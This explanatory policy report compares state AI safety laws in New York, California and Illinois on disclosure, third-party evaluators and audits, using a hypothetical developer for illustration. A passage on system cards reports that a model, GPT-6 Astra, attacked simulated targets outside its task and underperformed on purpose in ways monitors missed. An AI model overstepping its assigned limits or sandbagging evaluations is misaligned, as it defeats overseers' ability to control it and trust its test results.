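*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two laws' framework and transparency report requirements "identical." This is accurate for the transparency report's treatment of outside evaluators. New York's codified act, as copied in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, repeats SB 53's phrase "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" word for word and, like SB 53, does not define "third-party evaluator."

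The framework requirements differ slightly. New York's act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's legislators dropped the words "in specific detail" from SB 53 before passing it. If Northfield wrote only "We work with external experts where appropriate," New York's Attorney General could argue that the description wasn't detailed, which would be harder to argue in California. Northfield could still comply in New York by explaining in detail that it doesn't use outside assessors.

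New York's higher penalties could matter more for a company that repeatedly broke its promises. If Northfield skipped four outside tests, and a court counted each as a violation and treated the last three as later violations, New York could seek up to $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. The $10 million would be 1.25% of Northfield's $800 million in annual revenue.

New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline does little for outside testing, because neither law generally treats an evaluator's discovery of a dangerous ability as an incident.

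New York gives its regulator somewhat more control over developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule for sending them, while New York's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. Neither state requires the summaries to mention outside evaluators.

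Bores calls New York's law the strongest, which is fair for incident deadlines, fines and rulemaking. California's law is stronger on whistleblowers, since the amended RAISE Act does not itself protect them. An employee who knew that Northfield had given its outside testers six days instead of the promised ten would have to rely on other New York laws for protection.

New York largely copied California's text, so the similarity of the two laws is only weak evidence that the two legislatures independently decided disclosure was enough. New York's earlier decision to remove the audit requirement is better evidence, because legislators made it before the California committee had proposed an audit requirement for SB 53. But that decision shows only that lawmakers were willing to pass the bill without audits, and perhaps that they could not have passed it with them. It is not evidence of whether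 audits would have made models safer.

Comparing the two laws' results will also be difficult. Mostly the same large companies will have to comply with both, and a company can use one framework and one transparency report for both states. Californians could then benefit from the extra detail that New York requires, and if reports improved in 2027, researchers could not easily tell which law was responsible. A later New York rule on outside evaluators would be easier to study, because researchers could compare the same companies' reports before and after it. They would still have to account for other changes, such as the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

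### New York's oversight office

The main institutional difference is that New York has an office that implements the act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT, renew it at least every two years, and pay the office's costs. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day on top of the fees it owes.

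The state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The act charges developers "pro rata shares" of the office's costs but does not give a formula. If ten developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay just over $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated roughly the same starting price for an audit at their second level of assurance, in which auditors reproduce a company's tests. New York's developers could pay about as much for oversight as for a fairly thorough audit, although the act does not require an audit.

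Hochul's announcement says the office "will assess large frontier developers", which in the act means charging them fees, not evaluating their safety. The office reviews incident reports and publishes a yearly report from 2028, but the act does not expressly allow it to inspect a company's records or test its models.

The office could require outside assessment only if its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad, extends that far. The act authorizes rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples are information after a safety incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office.

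These powers probably allow the office to demand much better disclosure about outside evaluators. It could define "third-party evaluator" and "extent". It could also require Northfield to report how much time and access its evaluators had, how independent they were, and any limits on what they could publish. Such a rule would restore much of what California's legislators cut from SB 53 in September 2025. Northfield might object that the office may only "consider" such requirements, not impose them, but the clause would then have almost no purpose.

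A rule that made Northfield hire an outside evaluator would be much harder to defend. The office's additional power covers only reporting and publication, and legislators removed a mandatory audit from an earlier version of the same bill. The office could argue that the act requires developers to describe how they handle "using third parties", which seems to assume that they use some, but that clause only specifies what a framework must describe. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay calling for mandatory independent assessment, likewise concludes that the act leaves the matter "almost entirely to developer discretion". The office could more safely require a developer that used no outside evaluators to publish its reasons.

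So far the office has mostly been preparing for the act to take effect. In September 2026, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time hire, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November, New York had opened a registration portal and issued guidance that summaries of internal-use risks are due within 30 days of each quarter's end. The Attorney General had also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. National Law Review's guide for developers mentions no rule that defines outside evaluators or requires more detail about their work. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

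### State testing and a proposal to bring back the audit

New York is also paying for outside tests that the act does not require. In November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers are to test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Donors gave $30 million and the State University of New York added $25 million, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*.

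Researchers funded by the state and donors could be third parties even under the Working Group's strict definition, provided they had no commercial or contractual ties to developers. Their main limitation will probably be access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not fix this for unreleased models. The center's researchers could test the model Northfield sells, but they could not make Northfield provide a version without safeguards or its internal test logs. The act doesn't give them a safe harbor either.

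On May 15, 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the chapter amendment, Gounardes introduced S 10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), which would amend the law to require every large developer to hire a "third party verifier" each year. The verifier would check whether the developer had complied with its own framework and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to judge. These tasks resemble those in the audit clause that California removed from SB 53. The verifier would also have to review the developer's redactions and check whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings.

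The public would learn more from these reports than from the audits California considered for SB 53. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, whereas California's auditors would have sent confidential summaries to the Attorney General. If Northfield had promised 14 days of testing and carried out nine, readers might learn of it from the verifier even if Northfield did not disclose it. But the verifier would not have to test whether the model was dangerous.

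The bill also tries to limit conflicts of interest, though Northfield would still choose and pay its verifier. A developer could not make payment depend on the verifier's conclusions, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by DIGIT, which could also restrict verifiers' employees from later taking jobs with developers.

The Assembly version (New York State Assembly, 2026) was introduced on July 29 and went to the Committee on Science and Technology. National Law Review's November guide does not list yearly verification among developers' duties, which suggests that the proposal had not become law by then.

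## Audit laws of 2026 in Illinois and California

In 2026, Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement like the ones that legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. Two months later, California instead passed one law that regulates AI auditors and another that sets up voluntary assessments.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. That month, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. Much of the act repeats California's SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The audit requirement therefore applies to the companies that already have most of SB 53's duties, and it would cover Northfield, the hypothetical developer.

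A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore checks whether the company met these legal duties as well as whether it kept its own promises. For example, the auditor should notice if Northfield's transparency report failed to mention its outside evaluators. The required audit does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

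The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend any improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, list the people who carried out the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. It must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Readers would learn much more about the outsider's access from that description than from the "extent" of evaluators' involvement, which is all that SB 53 requires.

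Suppose Northfield promised 14 days of cyberattack testing but stopped after nine, and its safety committee voted before the last results arrived. An Illinois auditor could find both facts in the test logs and minutes and would have to report them if they were material. But the auditor would not have to judge whether 14 days was enough. The act gives auditors all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted copies of what the company published, but does not mention access to the model. The audit would probably not reveal that skilled outsiders could get the model to complete 23 exercises, not the 17 that Northfield's staff had counted.

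Northfield would choose and pay its auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No state body licenses auditors under the act. Northfield could also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises, which would protect its secrets but could make the findings harder to document.

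Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer may redact material for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but not to avoid embarrassment, so Northfield should have to leave in the finding about the nine days.

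State officials have no express right to the full report. If they ask for it, the developer may give them a redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General demand the unredacted report. Officials would therefore struggle to tell whether Northfield had redacted too much. The next year's auditor might be able to tell, because the audit covers the section that contains the redaction rules.

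The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations. Both maximums exceed Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of the least demanding kind of audit, so a company that skipped such an audit could pay more in fines than it saved. The penalty clause does not cover auditors, so the act itself sets no fine for careless or dishonest auditing.

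The first audit results in Illinois may take some time. The act does not require a framework until January 1, 2028, the day the audit duty begins, and it sets no deadline for completing an audit.

### How it compares with the audit SB 53 lost

California's committee amendments of July 2025 would have required audits from 2030. Illinois's audit starts earlier and gives the public far more information.

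| | Audit clause dropped from SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2030 | 2028 |
| Developers' yearly revenue | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and whether any part is too unclear to judge | Compliance with the framework and with the duties on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements |
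| What the public sees | Anonymized findings from all audits together | A summary and a redacted report for each developer |
| What the state receives | A confidential high-level summary | The redacted report |
| Maximum fine for knowingly refusing an audit | $100,000 if the refusal created no material risk of serious harm | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Maximum fine for the auditor | $10,000 | None in the act |

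The California clause would have handled vague promises better because it required the auditor to identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. An Illinois auditor has no such instruction. If Northfield wrote only "We work with external experts where appropriate" and then used none, the auditor might find no deviation to report. A conscientious auditor could still say that the framework barely describes Northfield's approach to third parties, even though the act requires it to describe that approach.

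### California's registry of auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026, CIO Dive reported. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same approval date, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced the signing of SB 813 in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists AB 1405 as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes, filed the same day.

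AB 1405 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029, to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Newsom's executive order of September 18 brought forward some deadlines in the two laws.

A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The final definition includes audits that companies commission voluntarily. An earlier text, copied in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), covered only audits that a state statute required, so a registry would not have applied to frontier developers until the legislature made them hire auditors.

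Registered auditors must describe their methods and qualifications to the agency. They may not audit their own work or a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. A former employee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The earlier text also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for Northfield could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job the day after finishing.

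The auditor's report must cover the results, any gaps in the auditor's access, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols where the audit covers them. The auditor gives this report to the company, which does not have to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of the law's independence standards. The main sanction for other auditors is removal from the registry, after which the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

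The law also protects the auditor's employees if they report their own firm for breaking the registry's rules, but not if they report the company they are auditing. If the auditor found that Northfield was ignoring its framework, the contract could still stop the auditor's staff from telling the state.

### Whether California requires an audit that the registry would cover

No California statute requires an audit of a frontier developer's management of catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but not to hire anyone to check their compliance. Under the enacted text of SB 813, no one has to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a July 2026 analysis that the state had not yet enacted any bill with an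 independent audit requirement for AI systems (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

Two bills then before the legislature, AB 2023 and SB 1119, proposed yearly audits for companion chatbot operators. The audits would check compliance with chatbot safety rules, not with a frontier AI framework.

Some news coverage described the new laws incorrectly, including a local report by Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require companies to hire one.

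The registry could still affect Northfield. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its own framework, so the controls it uses to do so are arguably "necessary for compliance with state law". If so, a firm that checked those controls in California would need to register from 2029, even if Northfield had hired it voluntarily or because Illinois required an audit. Firms hired to meet Illinois's requirement could therefore be among the first frontier auditors in California's registry.

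The definition probably excludes firms that only test models. If Harrow Labs, the hypothetical testing firm, ran the 40 cyberattack exercises on Northfield's model, it would be measuring the model's abilities, not examining the company's controls. California could therefore regulate people who read a developer's records more strictly than people who test its models for dangerous abilities.

### Voluntary assessment under SB 813

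SB 813 creates the status of *independent verification organization*, or IVO, for auditors. To qualify, an auditor must satisfy the Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, criteria, and procedures for suspending an IVO. It must consider applicants' technical staff, their conflicts of interest, and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

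A developer that wants an assessment could then hire an IVO at market rates, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to report its findings about any company. Northfield could commission an assessment and keep an unfavorable result private if its contract allowed.

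Northfield would mainly gain credibility, because it could tell customers that an organization with state-recognized expertise had examined its model. The agency must make clear that the state is not endorsing any AI system, but some customers may overlook that.

The first version of the bill would have benefited developers much more than the final law does. In April 2025, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee described that version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Legislators then weakened the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later removed the presumption. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

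Suppose criminals used Northfield's model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sued Northfield. Under the first version, certification would have been a defense. Under the second, the court would have assumed that Northfield had taken reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the law as enacted, the court can weigh the audit with the other evidence. The audit might even help the hospital if the hospital's lawyers obtained the report and found a warning that Northfield had ignored.

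The clause applies to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but it is unclear which standards will qualify. Under the June 2026 draft, a state commission would have written standards for AI systems. The final law has no commission and mainly directs the agency to consider existing standards when it decides who can be an IVO. Courts may have to decide whether a standard counts as "identified" if the agency only considered it.

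The Working Group, the governor's expert panel, favored third-party assessment but also wanted a safe harbor for evaluators. SB 813 provides no safe harbor, so its author, McNerney, was only partly right to say that it codified one of the panel's main recommendations.

### Supporters and critics

Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) cites Politico for the two companies' support of the California bills but doesn't explain why they supported them. Neither company was on the Assembly committee's list of supporters in July. Anthropic's support is unsurprising given its general position. In 2024 it wrote that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement but that the right standards were not yet obvious. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the risks had arrived and that it was time "to go beyond transparency".

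Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block releases that failed. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators have access to a developer's most capable models and be generally free to publish their concerns. The two California laws impose none of these requirements on developers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by supporting them, so their support is weak evidence that either would welcome a strict audit. Their public support for the Illinois bill, which the committee also reported, is better evidence because that law imposes a real duty on them.

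CalChamber opposed SB 813 unless it was amended. It argued that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI, and that the legal force of those standards was unclear. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that developers would face conflicting standards as other states built similar systems, citing a proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

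Both groups were criticizing the June draft. The final law dropped the commission and its two tiers of standards, which addressed much of CalChamber's complaint. The Senate had approved an earlier version 31–7 and accepted the final one 37–0. Legislators may have found it easier to agree on the final version because it requires so little of developers.

### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

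CalChamber, TechNet and two allied associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The associations had an interest in saying so, since a shortage of auditors is a good argument against mandatory audits. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both California bills, also saw no reliable standards for who was qualified to audit. Neither side said how many auditors there were.

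Illinois needs fairly few auditors, because it requires one audit a year from each large frontier developer and few companies meet that definition. A handful of competent firms could do this work by 2028, especially if accounting firms hired or contracted with AI safety specialists, as the Illinois act allows. Audits at Brundage and colleagues' second level, in which auditors spend months reproducing a company's tests, would need many more specialists.

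Ensuring that auditors are independent may be harder than finding enough of them. The people who best understand frontier models often work for the developers, used to work for them or have helped design their tests. California's ban on auditing one's own work would rightly exclude some of these people, but it would also shrink the pool of auditors. Auditing firms would have so few clients that losing one might eliminate much of their income.

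The California committee concluded from the associations' letter that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. That conclusion relies heavily on the opponents' stated reason. Companies might also object to the cost or to showing outsiders their records, and a registry would not change either. If companies accept an audit duty once the registry exists, the missing rules probably were the main obstacle.

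### Federal preemption and the White House accord

Federal law could still displace these state laws. President Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws cannot do this by itself, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Displacing them would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

One proposal in Congress would require more auditing than Illinois does. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. According to the California committee, the verifier would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the act.

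Illinois has prepared for a federal law of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers will be able to satisfy the state act by following federal rules that the state designates as equivalent or stricter. Those rules must require independent audits, so a federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify. Congress could still override the Illinois act.

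On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke its promise to hire an auditor would not, for that reason alone, break the law.

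### Whether disclosure was a first step toward audits

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. The text of the act fits this account, since Illinois legislators took most of SB 53's disclosure rules and added an audit of whether companies follow them. The frameworks that companies publish give auditors a standard to audit against.

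Support for audits also grew after SB 53 passed. Anthropic had praised that law for requiring disclosure without prescriptive technical rules, but nine months later its chief executive wanted binding tests. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations, as DLA Piper noted.

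Illinois legislators proposed audits before California enacted its disclosure law. Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which included a yearly third-party audit, in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Didech later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315. California's law gave him a text to build on and perhaps made SB 315 easier to pass. In California, too, a bill with audits, SB 1047, had preceded the disclosure law.

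California's record suggests that legislators did not intend disclosure as a temporary stage before mandatory audits. The Assembly committee found audit clauses in earlier versions of three other bills from 2025, on health-care AI and chatbots, and none of those clauses became law. In 2026 legislators passed two bills about AI auditing, but neither required an audit. They also wrote into SB 813 that it did not require one. If they had planned to require audits later, they could have set a distant start date, as the committee had proposed in 2025.

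SB 813's disclaimer applies only to that law, so a later legislature could still require audits. The registry would make such a requirement easier to carry out, because the state would already have rules for auditors and a list of them. Newsom's November 2026 recommendation of mandatory independent testing gives legislators a reason to reconsider requiring audits. For now, a developer in California can lawfully go without one.

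## What developers have reported since SB 53 took effect

When SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the largest developers already published system cards, many of which mentioned outside evaluators. The act could still have led developers to disclose more about those evaluators, or someone to hold developers to their published frameworks. The early evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, two public accusations against OpenAI and a state lawsuit. It does not show how Google, Meta or xAI responded.

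### Outside testing in the system cards

OpenAI sometimes discloses much more than the law requires. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, quotes the system card for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI reported there that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, assessed two pre-release versions of the model from April 2 to April 9. Readers therefore know who tested the model, what the testers looked for and how long they had. Northfield, the hypothetical developer, could probably have satisfied SB 53 by disclosing much less.

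But a named evaluator may not have been able to complete its tests. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, and OpenAI described those tests in less than a page of the card. The institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

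Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, which is slightly too strong because outsiders took part in the red-teaming. However, OpenAI organized those campaigns and reported their results, and the most independent evaluator could not check them. A company could truthfully list both the red-teamers and the evaluator as evidence of the "extent" of outside involvement.

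The amount of space Anthropic gives outside testing in its cards has changed little. In November 2025, before the act took effect, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section on third-party assessments that took up less than a page, on page 151. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic moved external testing forward to page 11 but again gave it about a page at most. The length of these sections is only a rough measure, because a developer can also report outside findings elsewhere in the card.

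In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development, and that external testing by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was consistent with this conclusion. A second opinion is useful here because Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but the summary gives METR's opinion in Anthropic's words.

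OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, includes findings unfavorable to the company. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers. The institute found that Astra sometimes acted beyond its assigned task in simulated cyber tests, even when the testers had stated the limits explicitly. According to Futurum Group, the model's written reasoning had also become harder to monitor, and Astra could deliberately underperform in tests in ways that specialized monitors missed. This ability to underperform undetected makes every favorable test result less certain, including those from outside testers.

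The institute later published its own figures. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 did not require the institute to publish these figures, and it would not have made them public if an agreement with OpenAI had kept them secret.

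By contrast, OpenAI described Astra in its safety overview as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Both accounts can be accurate, because they concern different tests. The institute's account is more informative about how Astra behaved when it was supposed to stay within a task.

OpenAI also expanded the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends, six days after release, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI explained which tests it had built after training and cautioned that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A dated log lets outsiders see what a developer changed, but SB 53 does not require one.

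### How long evaluators had, before and after

This table compares the time outside evaluators had for five releases from two companies, using dates from miclchen's collection of system cards and evaluators' reports. Five releases are far too few to represent the industry, and only GPT-5.5 came out after SB 53 took effect.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
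| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took place in one week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 22 days from the first version to preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

SecureBio's eight days fall within the range for 2025, so the table provides no evidence that evaluators got more or less time under the act. SecureBio tested only for biological risks, while METR looked at several kinds of threat, so a shorter test was not necessarily less thorough.

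The number of days also doesn't show who controlled the findings. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR said that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. Readers could take these conditions into account because METR disclosed them.

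OpenAI could impose the same condition today without mentioning it in a transparency report, because legislators dropped from SB 53 the duty to disclose such limits. Readers now learn of such a limit only if the developer chooses to disclose it or an evaluator who is free to mention it does so.

The GPT-5 tests also show why leaving "third party" undefined is a problem. Miclchen cautions that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and should not count as an independent third party. SB 53 does not say whether a developer may list an investor among its outside evaluators.

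### Two safety policies at each company

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic has long had a Responsible Scaling Policy, and in the Fable 5 card it also assessed risks under its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the newer OpenAI document as the one SB 53 requires.

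A developer has sensible reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework. The policy may contain ambitions that the company would not want a court to enforce, while the framework can follow the wording of the law. But outsiders may not know which promises are binding. If Northfield had promised 14 days of testing in its voluntary policy and "appropriate" testing in its legal framework, it could argue that testing for nine days broke only the voluntary promise. A company that advertised the stricter policy while following the looser one might still have to answer for a misleading statement.

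Companies can also weaken their voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that assesses nine leading companies about twice a year. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, in the edition available in July 2026, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models reached certain levels of danger. The index covers more than disclosure, so it does not measure how well SB 53 works, but the finding shows that the act has not stopped companies from weakening their commitments. SB 53 lets a developer weaken even the framework the law requires, if it publishes the change and a justification.

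### Why improvements are hard to credit to SB 53

If system cards had become much more detailed in 2026, the act would have been only one possible reason. Developers were already disclosing more before it passed. Their scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose between 2023 and 2024.

European rules may be another cause of these disclosures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also calls for outside evaluation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four categories of risk that the European code identifies: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. OpenAI apparently wrote one document to satisfy several governments.

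In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding third-party evaluators inside it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match this. SB 53 does not require companies to give outside evaluators access. If access improves in 2027, better explanations than the law may include these pledges, the White House accord that both companies signed later that September, and public alarm about that summer's AI incidents.

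SB 53 would make the pledges legally binding only if the two companies wrote them into their California frameworks. The next versions of those frameworks will therefore be better evidence of the companies' commitment than the announcements were.

Researchers could test the act more cleanly by studying companies that grow past $500 million in yearly revenue. They could compare what such a company disclosed about evaluators before and after the duty began, and use companies that were already covered to account for general trends. For now, SB 53's most visible effect is that critics can accuse a company of breaking the law when it breaks a safety promise, and one group has done so twice.

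### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first accusation came within six weeks of the act taking effect, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI released the model, which is designed for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework, meaning that OpenAI considered it capable enough to facilitate significant cyber harm.

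The safeguards in question are meant to keep a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card published with the model.

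Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of failing to follow its plan or update it before the release. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could prove the new model lacked autonomy, however the documents were worded, because OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

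OpenAI's evidence on that point came from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Outsiders could read the framework and the card but could not check how the experts had reached their conclusion. An auditor with access to the records could have reported what evidence the group saw, and an outside evaluator could have tested the model's autonomy directly.

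OpenAI may have been right about what it had intended to promise, but a company that writes its own rules benefits if it can also decide what they mean on the day it releases a model. The audit clause that legislators removed from SB 53 would have suited this dispute well because it would have required auditors to point out unclear promises, although the first audits were not due until 2030.

Neither critic was neutral. Encode had sponsored SB 53. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also subpoenaed both groups in connection with its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, Midas's founder, had publicly objected. An OpenAI executive said that serving subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure and that the company had not opposed SB 53. This history is a reason to check the groups' claims against the documents, though only the claims about wording can be checked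 that way, not those about the internal judgment.

The Attorney General's office responded to Nolan's question about the allegation by saying it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally decline to do so, but the response left OpenAI's customers without an official answer on whether the company's interpretation was acceptable. No other state office could give one, because SB 53 does not authorize any agency to rule on what a framework means.

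### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second accusation, which was easier to check than its first. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in the four risk categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each, with further safeguards at higher tiers. Forlini and her colleague found neither these tiers nor sections matching the categories in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

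OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulations. Under the Preparedness Framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating. Readers who cared only about cyberattacks therefore received a serious warning, though not in the form OpenAI had promised.

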